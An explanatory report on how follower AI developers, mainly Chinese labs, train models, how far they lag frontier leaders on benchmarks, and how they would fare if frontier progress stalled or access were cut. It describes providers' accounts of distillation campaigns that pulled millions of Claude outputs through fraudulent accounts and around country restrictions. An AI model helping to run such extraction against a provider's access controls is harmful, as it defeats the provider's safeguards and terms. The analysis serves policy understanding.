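# How follower AI developers would fare if frontier training stalled or access to frontier models were cut

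## Leaders, followers and the two scenarios

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. The frontier is the highest capability anyone has reached, and a company whose best model is at or near it is a frontier developer, or leader. Many more developers, the followers, reach the same capabilities later. They include Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models) and Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi). They also include rich American firms such as Microsoft, which claims only that its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 is among the strongest models of its size (Microsoft AI, 2026). Many followers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

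Most followers have far less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and examines how developers that spend so much less could keep up. They can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or use distillation, which means training their own model (the student) on the outputs of another developer's stronger model (the teacher). Companies also routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, which Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls legitimate. Anthropic objects to rivals distilling its model Claude in violation of its terms of service.

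Two events could upset this arrangement. If the leaders stopped improving, the followers might catch up. If the followers lost access to new outputs from the leaders' models, they might fall further behind. A government that asks the leaders to slow down will want to know who would overtake them. A company that closes a rival's accounts will want to know whether this has significantly harmed the rival. Answering either question requires knowing which parts of a follower's model come from another developer's model.

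### How a follower builds a model

Few developers publish the data from the later stages of training. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, publishes everything, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the outside models used at each step. The larger Olmo 3 model has only 32 billion parameters, against 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, but followers that train larger models go through broadly the same stages.

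Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026); the Olmo team used up to 5.9 trillion. This stage doesn't require a teacher model, but the base model still learns something from other models' output, because the web is now full of text that chatbots wrote. That text includes reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its answer. Microsoft AI reports that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distilling from other companies' models, but Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, is moderately sceptical that Microsoft removed every such trace from its data.

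Mid-training is a shorter run on text that developers choose for quality, much of it mathematics and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as preparation for reinforcement learning that instills habits such as checking a result or backtracking from a dead end. The guide cites an experiment, OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement-learning recipe produced strong gains on a Qwen base model but failed entirely on a Llama base model, whose mid-training had lacked that kind of text.

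Outside models write much of the training text for this stage. The Olmo team used Qwen3 to rewrite mathematical web pages and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. They also added reasoning traces from several models, including Google's Gemini. Synthetic reasoning text makes up about 8 billion of the stage's 100 billion tokens. A follower with a strong model of its own can use that model instead. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's developers did this for a coding model, with their own larger coding model as the teacher.

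Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model learns to imitate worked examples, each with a request, some reasoning steps and a good answer. Olmo's larger model was trained on about 2.25 million of them. Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1 wrote much of the reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote test cases that weeded out faulty programs. Further imitation of reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B made Olmo worse, which the team took as a sign that it had nearly exhausted what it could learn from imitation. The same traces were still useful for comparisons, in which the team paired each one with a much poorer answer from a tiny model and trained Olmo to prefer the better of the two.

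In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The model has to make the attempts itself, but the tasks and grades can come from elsewhere. A program can check a sum, but judging an essay takes a person or a model. For open-ended requests, the Olmo team used Qwen3 32B as the judge. *Autodata (2026)* describes a similar setup, in which Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 scored a small Qwen model's answers against lists of marking criteria. DeepSeek instead has V4 grade its own hard-to-check answers, with the help of a small set of human annotations.

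Recent followers rely heavily on this stage. *Kimi K3* (2026) highlights reinforcement learning in its summary of the later training. DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model in each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then distills them into a single model, so it owns both the teachers and the student.

### One coding task, two ways to learn it

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a list of meetings, some of them overlapping, and returns the busy blocks of time. The task comes with ten tests, each pairing a list of meetings with the correct blocks.

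A follower who distils sends the task to a leader's model and gets back a program, perhaps with an explanation. It runs the tests, keeps the program if it passes, and trains the student to predict that text token by token. The student learns only from this text, whereas distillation in its original, technical sense trains it to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, including the teacher's second and third choices. Nathan Lambert, a member of the Olmo team, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the leaders' commercial interfaces do not expose the information this requires. They also hide the full reasoning trace by default. A follower can get both from an open-weight teacher.

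The other way is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The student attempts the task itself, say eight times. Each complete attempt is a rollout. A program runs the ten tests on each rollout and gives a reward of 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. Ettinger and colleagues then compute an advantage for each rollout, which is its reward minus the average of its group:

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_8)

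If two of the eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the successful text more likely and the failed text less likely. The method uses no text from a teacher model, and Beren argues that adding some would do harm, since the method works by correcting what the student does. Most of the money goes on generating the attempts. For the larger Olmo model, the team used about five times as much computing power on generation as on the training updates.

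RLVR gets stuck when all eight attempts fail, because the formula then gives every attempt an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing. If a model solves the task with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in eight is 1 − (1 − p)^8. That chance is only 0.8% at p = 0.1%, which wastes nearly all the computing power, but 57% at p = 10%. Cold-start data are worked examples that raise p from around 0.1% to something like 10%, and a stronger model can supply them cheaply.

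Followers have other sources of training data besides distillation. Beren describes a fallback in which the developer lets the model try many times, keeps the rare successes and fine-tunes the model on them. If the model succeeds 0.1% of the time, each success takes about a thousand attempts, so the method works but uses a lot of compute, which most followers are short of. Developers can also pay human experts to write solutions. American companies already spend billions of dollars on this, by Beren's account, and Chinese companies could do the same at home, though it would be slower and more expensive than distillation.

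The student also learns nothing from a group in which all eight attempts succeed. When training the smaller Olmo model, the team threw out tasks that the model already solved more than 62.5% of the time. An improving student therefore keeps needing harder tasks with reliable tests, even after it no longer needs a cold start. Beren considers a shortage of varied tasks that a model cannot cheat on, along with noise in the grading, a more serious bottleneck than getting the first successes. Another company's model can help write tasks and tests, as can the follower's own engineers.

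### The two scenarios

In a frontier stall, the leaders' best models stop improving or improve much more slowly. In an access cut, followers can no longer obtain new outputs from frontier models. There are four possible cases: a stall alone, a cut alone, both, or neither.

| | Followers can get fresh frontier outputs | Followers cannot get fresh frontier outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier advances** | Roughly the present arrangement: the target moves, and so do the teachers | Access cut: the target moves, while followers work with old outputs, open-weight models and their own efforts |
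| **Frontier stalls** | Frontier stall: the target stands still, and so do the teachers, who remain available | Stall and cut together: the target stands still, and followers must reach it with what they have |

One reason to expect followers to catch up in a stall is that the leaders would stop advancing. At present, even a follower that learned a leader's methods on the day of a release would still need to train a new model, and Epoch AI notes that the leaders gain further ground in the meantime. Followers would also know that the leaders' level of capability can be reached. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one developer has shown that something is possible, others put a lot of effort into it, as several did after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model.

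Followers might not reach the leaders' level even if frontier training stalled. The leaders have shown only that it can be reached on their budgets, and a follower with a tenth of the compute may need better methods to reach it at all. Teacher models would also help less than they do now, because a teacher that has stopped improving has less to offer as the student approaches its level. The Olmo team's trouble with the Qwen traces suggests that the gains from imitation can end early.

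The worry that a cut would strand followers starts from their shortage of compute. Just Security cites a suggestion from the Brookings Institution that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers come close to American performance with so much less compute. If so, some of their progress depends on access to frontier models and would stop if that access were cut. Whether a cut would strand them depends on how large that part is (the arithmetic comes later, with the forecasts).

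Beren thinks distillation contributes little, mostly by priming a model for RLVR, which produces the big gains. But the OctoThinker result suggests that RLVR may achieve nothing on a base model without the right preparation. The two are compatible if a follower can prepare its base model without distilling from a foreign one, and this can be tested.

A cut might even help followers in the long run. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert relays the investor Kevin Xu's argument that companies that rely on distillation never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, and that a cut would force them to learn.

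### Kinds of stall

Followers may not be able to tell from the leaders' published models whether the frontier has stalled. In a release stall, the leaders keep improving their models internally but do not make them generally available. Followers could then catch up with the best model on sale while the real frontier moved further ahead. They would also be unable to use the newest models as teachers, so for them a release stall belongs in the top right of the table, with the access cuts. The leaders could still use their unreleased models to write training data for the next ones.

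The cause of a true stall matters as much. A stall by choice became a practical question in 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) describes it as a request for the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. Zvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes a reading of the letter that likens a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to only not bolting a rocket engine to the car. Under pacing, the frontier still advances, so followers gain ground on the leaders only if they move faster.

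A voluntary stall leaves the followers' money, chips and staff untouched, so catching up looks easiest in this case. In June 2026 Anthropic declined to call for an immediate pause by one company alone, arguing that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (Quartz, 2026). Its condition for a credible slowdown is that well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, all stop and can verify that the others have. An agreement that broad would also bind the strongest followers, leaving them no opportunity to catch up.

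Other causes of a stall would hit followers directly. If investors lost interest in AI, a small developer might run out of money before a leader did, though Microsoft would not. A chip shortage would slow everyone, and the developers with the fewest chips might have to choose between training a new model and serving customers. Diminishing returns, by contrast, should help followers narrow the gap. If ten times more compute brought the leaders almost no improvement, their main advantage, compute, would lose most of its value, while followers could still improve until they reached the same limit.

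### Kinds of cut

Followers get frontier outputs largely through the same commercial interfaces that businesses use, and providers have to trade off preventing misuse against easy access (Toner 2026, testimony to the US Senate). Providers can therefore limit access without cutting it off entirely. They can hide the reasoning traces but still sell the answers. They can refuse customers from certain countries, as Anthropic does, although several Chinese developers have reportedly got around that. They can also reserve their best model for selected customers or offer it only inside their own products. Lambert thought it unlikely that any leading company would stop selling access through an interface soon.

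After any kind of cut in access, a follower keeps the outputs it has already collected and can reuse them on every later base model. It also keeps every open-weight model it has downloaded, including access to the model's probabilities and reasoning traces. Several of Olmo 3's main teachers were open-weight models, and Lambert describes Nvidia's Nemotron models as in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Some of these open-weight models were themselves trained partly on the leaders' outputs, so a follower can keep learning from the frontier indirectly.

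However, this stock would become outdated, because old outputs would not show followers how to reproduce skills that the leaders' models acquire after the cut. New open-weight models would still be released, but mostly by other followers subject to the same cut.

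## How far behind followers are

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model matched a score that a leader's released model had first reached 93 days earlier. Other measurements from that year put the best Chinese and open-weight models from a few weeks to ten months behind the frontier. Much of the spread comes from which tests people use and how they convert scores into months.

### One scale for many benchmarks

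A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that yields a score, and it stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. To follow progress over several years, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method, which draws on item response theory, a technique examiners use to compare students who took different tests.

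Each AI model m has a single capability C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope k_b, which is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k_b (C_m − D_b)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 150 should score 50%, a model at 155 should score 73% and a model at 165 should score 95%. Above that the curve flattens, so the benchmark is little use for distinguishing a model at 170 from one at 175.

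Epoch AI uses only the benchmark scores to estimate model capabilities and benchmark difficulties and slopes, choosing the values that together best reproduce those scores. Models tested on several benchmarks allow it to put them all on a common scale. If the same models score 90% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second is harder, and Epoch AI can then compare a new model tested only on the second with an old model tested only on the first.

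The fit yields only relative positions, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark results. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model could complete with a 50% success rate. The index shows the frontier rising steadily, which the method does not assume because it uses neither dates nor compute. Epoch AI measures that rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

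New results change the whole fit, including the scores of old models. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. In a later fit, the gap was 10.7 points, although neither model had changed. At 14 points a year, the extra 2.9 points equal two and a half months.

### From points to months

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Epoch AI gives it 157.3 points, 5.2 fewer than the 162.5 it gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the highest score at the time.

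The gap in months depends on when the frontier passed Kimi K3's score of 157.3. No leader released a model with exactly that score, but OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, scored 156.2, and its GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scored 158.6. Kimi K3 appeared 161 days after the first and 133 days after the second, so it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) reached the same range from a preliminary score in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

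A straight line between the two neighbours narrows this to a single figure:

(157.33 − 156.22) / (158.55 − 156.22) = 0.48

Kimi K3 therefore sits about halfway between them, at a level the frontier would have passed in mid-February, which makes the lag 4.9 months. Dividing the point gap by the frontier's 14 points of progress a year gives 4.4 months. scaling01 prefers a third method, which is to fit one trendline to the best American models and another to the best Chinese ones, then measure the distance between the lines, because the result doesn't depend on which model came out most recently. This gives a lag of 6.1 months.

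None of these estimates accounts for uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the leaders' scores stay fixed, a score at the bottom of that interval would put Kimi K3 just below GPT-5.2 Pro and at least seven months behind. A score at the top would put it above GPT-5.4 Pro and perhaps three or four months behind.

The choice of index matters even more. On the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 scores between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 49 and 37 days earlier, so the lag is 1.2 to 1.6 months. Tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the index's weight, and the index does not adjust for each benchmark's difficulty. scaling01 treats this index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a measure of general capability, which seems about right.

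Commentators disagreed just as widely. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had closed to something like "a matter of weeks", according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* (Flanders-China, 2026). Zvi, in *On Kimi K3* (2026), estimated it at four months or more, with a median guess of six months.

### Looking back and looking ahead

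The lags cited so far are all backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag is the time a follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which nobody can measure until the follower gets there.

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek matched it on several benchmarks 4.3 months later with R1, released on 20 January 2025. This gap was DeepSeek's backward-looking lag in January and its forward-looking lag in September, though nobody in September could have known how long it would be.

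The two lags are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. If the gap is 8 points and the leader gained 14 points a year, the leader covered that distance in about seven months, but a follower gaining 10 points a year would need almost ten. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, scaling01's trendlines imply a forward-looking lag of 11 months, much longer than Kimi K3's backward-looking lag. Zvi makes a similar point when he comments that "the months are denser now", since a follower five months behind has more to catch up on when the leaders are moving faster.

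### When a follower counts as having caught up

Epoch AI's main series compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the comparison for the first five months of that year and found a lag of four months, or 8 points.

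For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date when the overall leader was not significantly better. To judge significance, it refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. It counted an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if the model beat the leader in at least 5% of the refits.

This rule tends to understate followers' lag, because the more uncertain the scores are, the more refits happen to favor them. When Epoch AI instead required the follower's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The 8-point gap implies a similar lag of nearly seven months, at 14 points a year. Six or seven months is the better estimate of how long ago the frontier was at the followers' level.

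Epoch AI's comparison of China with the United States uses another rule, which treats two models as equal if they are within one point. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models lagged US models by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The 14-month lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed until May 2024.

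### Public and private tests

Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on similar tasks or leaving the test questions in its training data. If followers do this more than leaders, public benchmarks will make them look closer to the leaders than they are.

The clearest case is DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested it on benchmarks selected in advance, including some that are not public, and found that it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro's ECI score is also close to GPT-5's, at 149.2 compared with 150.

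CAISI uses a method similar to ECI's but simpler. It fits a difficulty for each task rather than each benchmark, and it doesn't fit slopes. On its scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

That difference is large on PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%. On the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, they scored 79% and 46%. Almost none of the difference shows up in the public mathematics contests, where both models score above 95%. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own rented servers and reproduced DeepSeek's reported result on one science benchmark, so a faulty installation probably doesn't explain V4 Pro's lower scores.

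CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar result for another Chinese developer. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, had rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, the model scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for the older Opus 4.6. Overall, CAISI rated it level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out.

*How far behind are open models?* (Ihle et al., 2026) makes a wider comparison, using eight private and nine public benchmarks. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold that an open-weight model crossed, it counts the months between the first closed model to cross it and the first open-weight one. The lag was 8 to 10 months on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the public ones.

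These numbers are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. A strong new open-weight model may cross several thresholds at once, and Ihle and colleagues count the age of each, including the old, easy ones. Kimi K2.5 produced a ten-month data point this way, although it was less than ten months behind. The contrast between public and private tests is more robust, because Ihle and colleagues count both the same way.

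Some of the contrast may still come from testing problems that make followers look further behind than they are. To keep the questions on private benchmarks private, testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies, and a badly configured host lowers the score. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could raise its models' scores.

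Followers' gains are not confined to public tests. Artificial Analysis reports in *Kimi K3* that the model came second on AA-Briefcase, a fully private test of office work involving thousands of files. It scored 1,543, against Fable 5's 1,574, but took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. On balance, though, the private results suggest that the ECI, which relies heavily on public benchmarks, makes the lag look too short, as Epoch AI itself warns.

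### Behind in what?

A follower's lag varies by task, and a single figure averages over those differences. Moonshot released Kimi K3 with results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But 24 of the 35 test vision or work as an agent, and none tests cybersecurity or long documents. Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath, but it matched Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips.

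Cybersecurity is the skill that governments have measured most carefully. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer exercises it did only as well as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The main long exercise simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

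The same results can support different estimates of the lag. AISI describes V4 Pro as comparable to Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, which puts it five months behind. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reads those results as placing it between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which was more than eight months old.

A developer with a short lag on cyber tasks can still be far from matching the leaders. GLM-5.2 matched models released before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI has seen. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, CAISI scores GLM-5.2 at 21% and Mythos Preview at 57%.

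Kimi K3 closed part of that gap. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly found that it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, it did not gain full control of the target program in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20.

More recent figures are at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It also lists a September figure of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, a task few developers are likely to have trained for.

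### Release dates and unreleased models

The 93-day figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a different Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka looks for the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the current leader, Fable 5.2, had 368.

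When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days, and it then grew by a day every day. Followers release major models months apart, so any measured lag depends partly on how recent the last release was. Epoch AI's daily averages smooth out this variation, while the figures for Kimi K3 are from its release day, when a follower's lag is shortest.

The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Raschka uses the day the weights become public, which gives 95 days for Kimi K3. Moonshot had announced the model earlier in July, so using the announcement date would make the lag shorter.

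A leader can also have a working model well before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its release. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview at 161 ECI points, a level no other released model reached until GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. If the staff version was equally capable, the lag for any follower that reaches 161 would be about two months longer when counted from internal use than from GPT-5.5 Pro's release. Followers also hold back finished models, but outsiders don't know for how long. scaling01 suspects that American companies test for safety more thoroughly, and that this might add a month to the true lag.

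These scales omit some models, because Epoch AI can score only those with enough public results and the leaders do not always release their best. If the leaders stopped releasing models, followers would therefore appear to be catching up. scaling01 thinks unreleased models explain part of Kimi K3's apparent success, because Anthropic and OpenAI had presumably already finished stronger ones by July.

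### Which followers

Most published estimates of the lag are for the best open-weight or Chinese model at a given time, so the typical follower is further behind. The table applies the Kimi K3 calculation to Epoch AI's scores for several followers' strongest models from the spring and summer of 2026.

| Developer | Model | Released (2026) | ECI | Lag at release (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 4.4–5.3 |
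| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August | 156.4 | 4.9–5.8 |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | 154.3 | 6.9–7.7 |
| xAI (US) | Grok 4.5 | 8 July | 153.9 | 6.9–7.6 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.0 | 6.9–8.3 |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4 Flash 0731 | 31 July | 154.4 | 7.6–8.4 |
| Thinking Machines (US) | Inkling-Small | 15 July | 150.2 | 9.2–11.2 |
| Nvidia (US) | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4 June | 143.1 | 14.1–17.5 |
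| Mistral (France) | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 28 April | 142.5 | 16.3–19.5 |

Nationality and money don't explain the order. Meta and xAI were about two months further behind than Moonshot. Raschka found a similar pattern among open-weight models in December, when Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Even a leader can drop in the ranking between releases. In July, Google's best ECI score was 154.6, from a February model, and this put Google below Kimi K3.

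Averages over longer periods also depend on which developers count as followers. Before mid-2024, some of the best open-weight models were American, especially Meta's Llama series. Ihle and colleagues found that counting only Chinese models noticeably lengthened the lag before Llama 3.1 (July 2024) but made little difference from then on. This is one reason Epoch AI's seven-month average for China is longer than its three-month average for open-weight models.

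### What a lag leaves open

The length of a follower's lag doesn't show what caused it. Of two followers that are five months behind, one might copy each of the leaders' models and take five months to do it, while the other might develop everything itself but have started five months later. Losing access to the leaders' models would severely hamper the first but hardly affect the second.

scaling01 tries to get at the cause by comparing skills. Leaders block many requests about hacking, so a follower that depends on distillation should be weaker there than elsewhere, and GLM-5.2's modest showing on AISI's long exercises seems to fit. But CAISI's results for the same model do not. They put GLM-5.2 level with a four-month-old model on cyber tasks and with a six-month-old model overall, so hacking was, if anything, one of its better subjects. Kimi K3's weak results on exploits fit the theory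 better, though Moonshot may just have trained its model less on that kind of work.

Present lags are also a poor guide to how followers would fare if the frontier stalled or access ended, because every measurement comes from a period when the leaders were advancing and selling access to their models. In a stall, different ways of calculating the lag could also give different answers. Suppose the leaders stop at 170 points and a follower reaches 170 a year later. Raschka's method would put the follower a year behind, because it counts back to the first day a leader had that score. Epoch AI's method would give a lag of zero, because it looks for the most recent day on which the leader was no better. The point gap would also be zero, which makes it the safer measure of catching up in a stall.

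## What followers take from frontier models, and whether it can be stopped

The leading developers have more direct evidence of copying because they log the traffic to their models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all published some of what they found. Anthropic's logs suggest that Chinese developers collected Claude's outputs in very large quantities. It is far less clear how much those outputs improved the Chinese developers' models.

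### What the providers recorded

In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained more than 16 million replies from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It traced the accounts to the companies using network addresses and other technical data, and in DeepSeek's case to specific researchers.

DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 exchanges. In some, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an existing answer, which yields reasoning traces for training. In others, it asked for harmless substitutes for politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to steer away from such questions. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria, as Qwen3 32B did for Olmo 3. Lambert, in Interconnects, thinks it extremely unlikely that these grades fed a live reinforcement-learning run, because the access was spread over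 so many accounts. He suspects a small team was experimenting.

Moonshot (3.4 million exchanges) and MiniMax (13 million) mainly wanted Claude's skill as an agent, meaning its ability to carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor. Moonshot also sought help with computer vision and data analysis, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so it evidently valued outputs from the newest model.

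The next accusation was larger. Operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to an Anthropic letter that Freifeld (2026) described on 24 June in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. In September, Anthropic reported 151 million exchanges by Alibaba-affiliated operators between May and July, aimed at Claude's reasoning (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to a news report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice. The campaign apparently continued after the public accusation in June, since the second period runs into July.

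By September Anthropic was also describing less direct methods. It said that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude and trained on its replies, and that other developers had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with American models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) links MiniMax to a resale service that offered Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set up the service to collect users' conversations with those models.

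One of the later disclosures casts doubt on scaling01's idea that followers who distil should be weak at hacking. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses Zhipu of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading American models. If the accusation is right, strength at hacking is no evidence that a follower built its models without distilling.

OpenAI and Google have disclosed less. Google recorded over 100,000 prompts in a single campaign to extract reasoning but did not name who ran it, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. OpenAI described a "maturing ecosystem" whose methods changed as OpenAI's defences did.

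### Chinese papers and Chinese replies

Public documents describe some of the practice. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) is based on a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini, producing 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. In 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, and trained a smaller model on the plans.

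These published projects used fairly old teacher models, and the only one with a stated size is tiny. They show that the practice is ordinary, but they neither confirm nor contradict Anthropic's account of the covert campaigns.

Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters. At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials answered American complaints by defending distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. An American official familiar with the talks told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

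### From exchanges to training tokens

Lambert assumes that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which puts the February total at 150 to 400 billion tokens. The table uses his range for each of Anthropic's attributions.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges | Tokens, on Lambert's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
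| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba-affiliated | 22 April–5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion |
| Alibaba-affiliated | May–July 2026 | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion |

Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set held 20 billion tokens, and Lambert considers a set ten times that size reasonable. MiniMax therefore collected roughly enough for the whole fine-tuning stage of a large model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1. CNAS compares this with the February total and concludes that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". A third is 50 to 130 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The companies also took unequal shares, and DeepSeek's is smaller than R1's fine-tuning set.

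Alibaba's figure of 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens far exceeds any fine-tuning set mentioned so far and equals 5 to 11% of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro. Either the Qwen team also used Claude's text in earlier stages of training, or most of those tokens never became training text.

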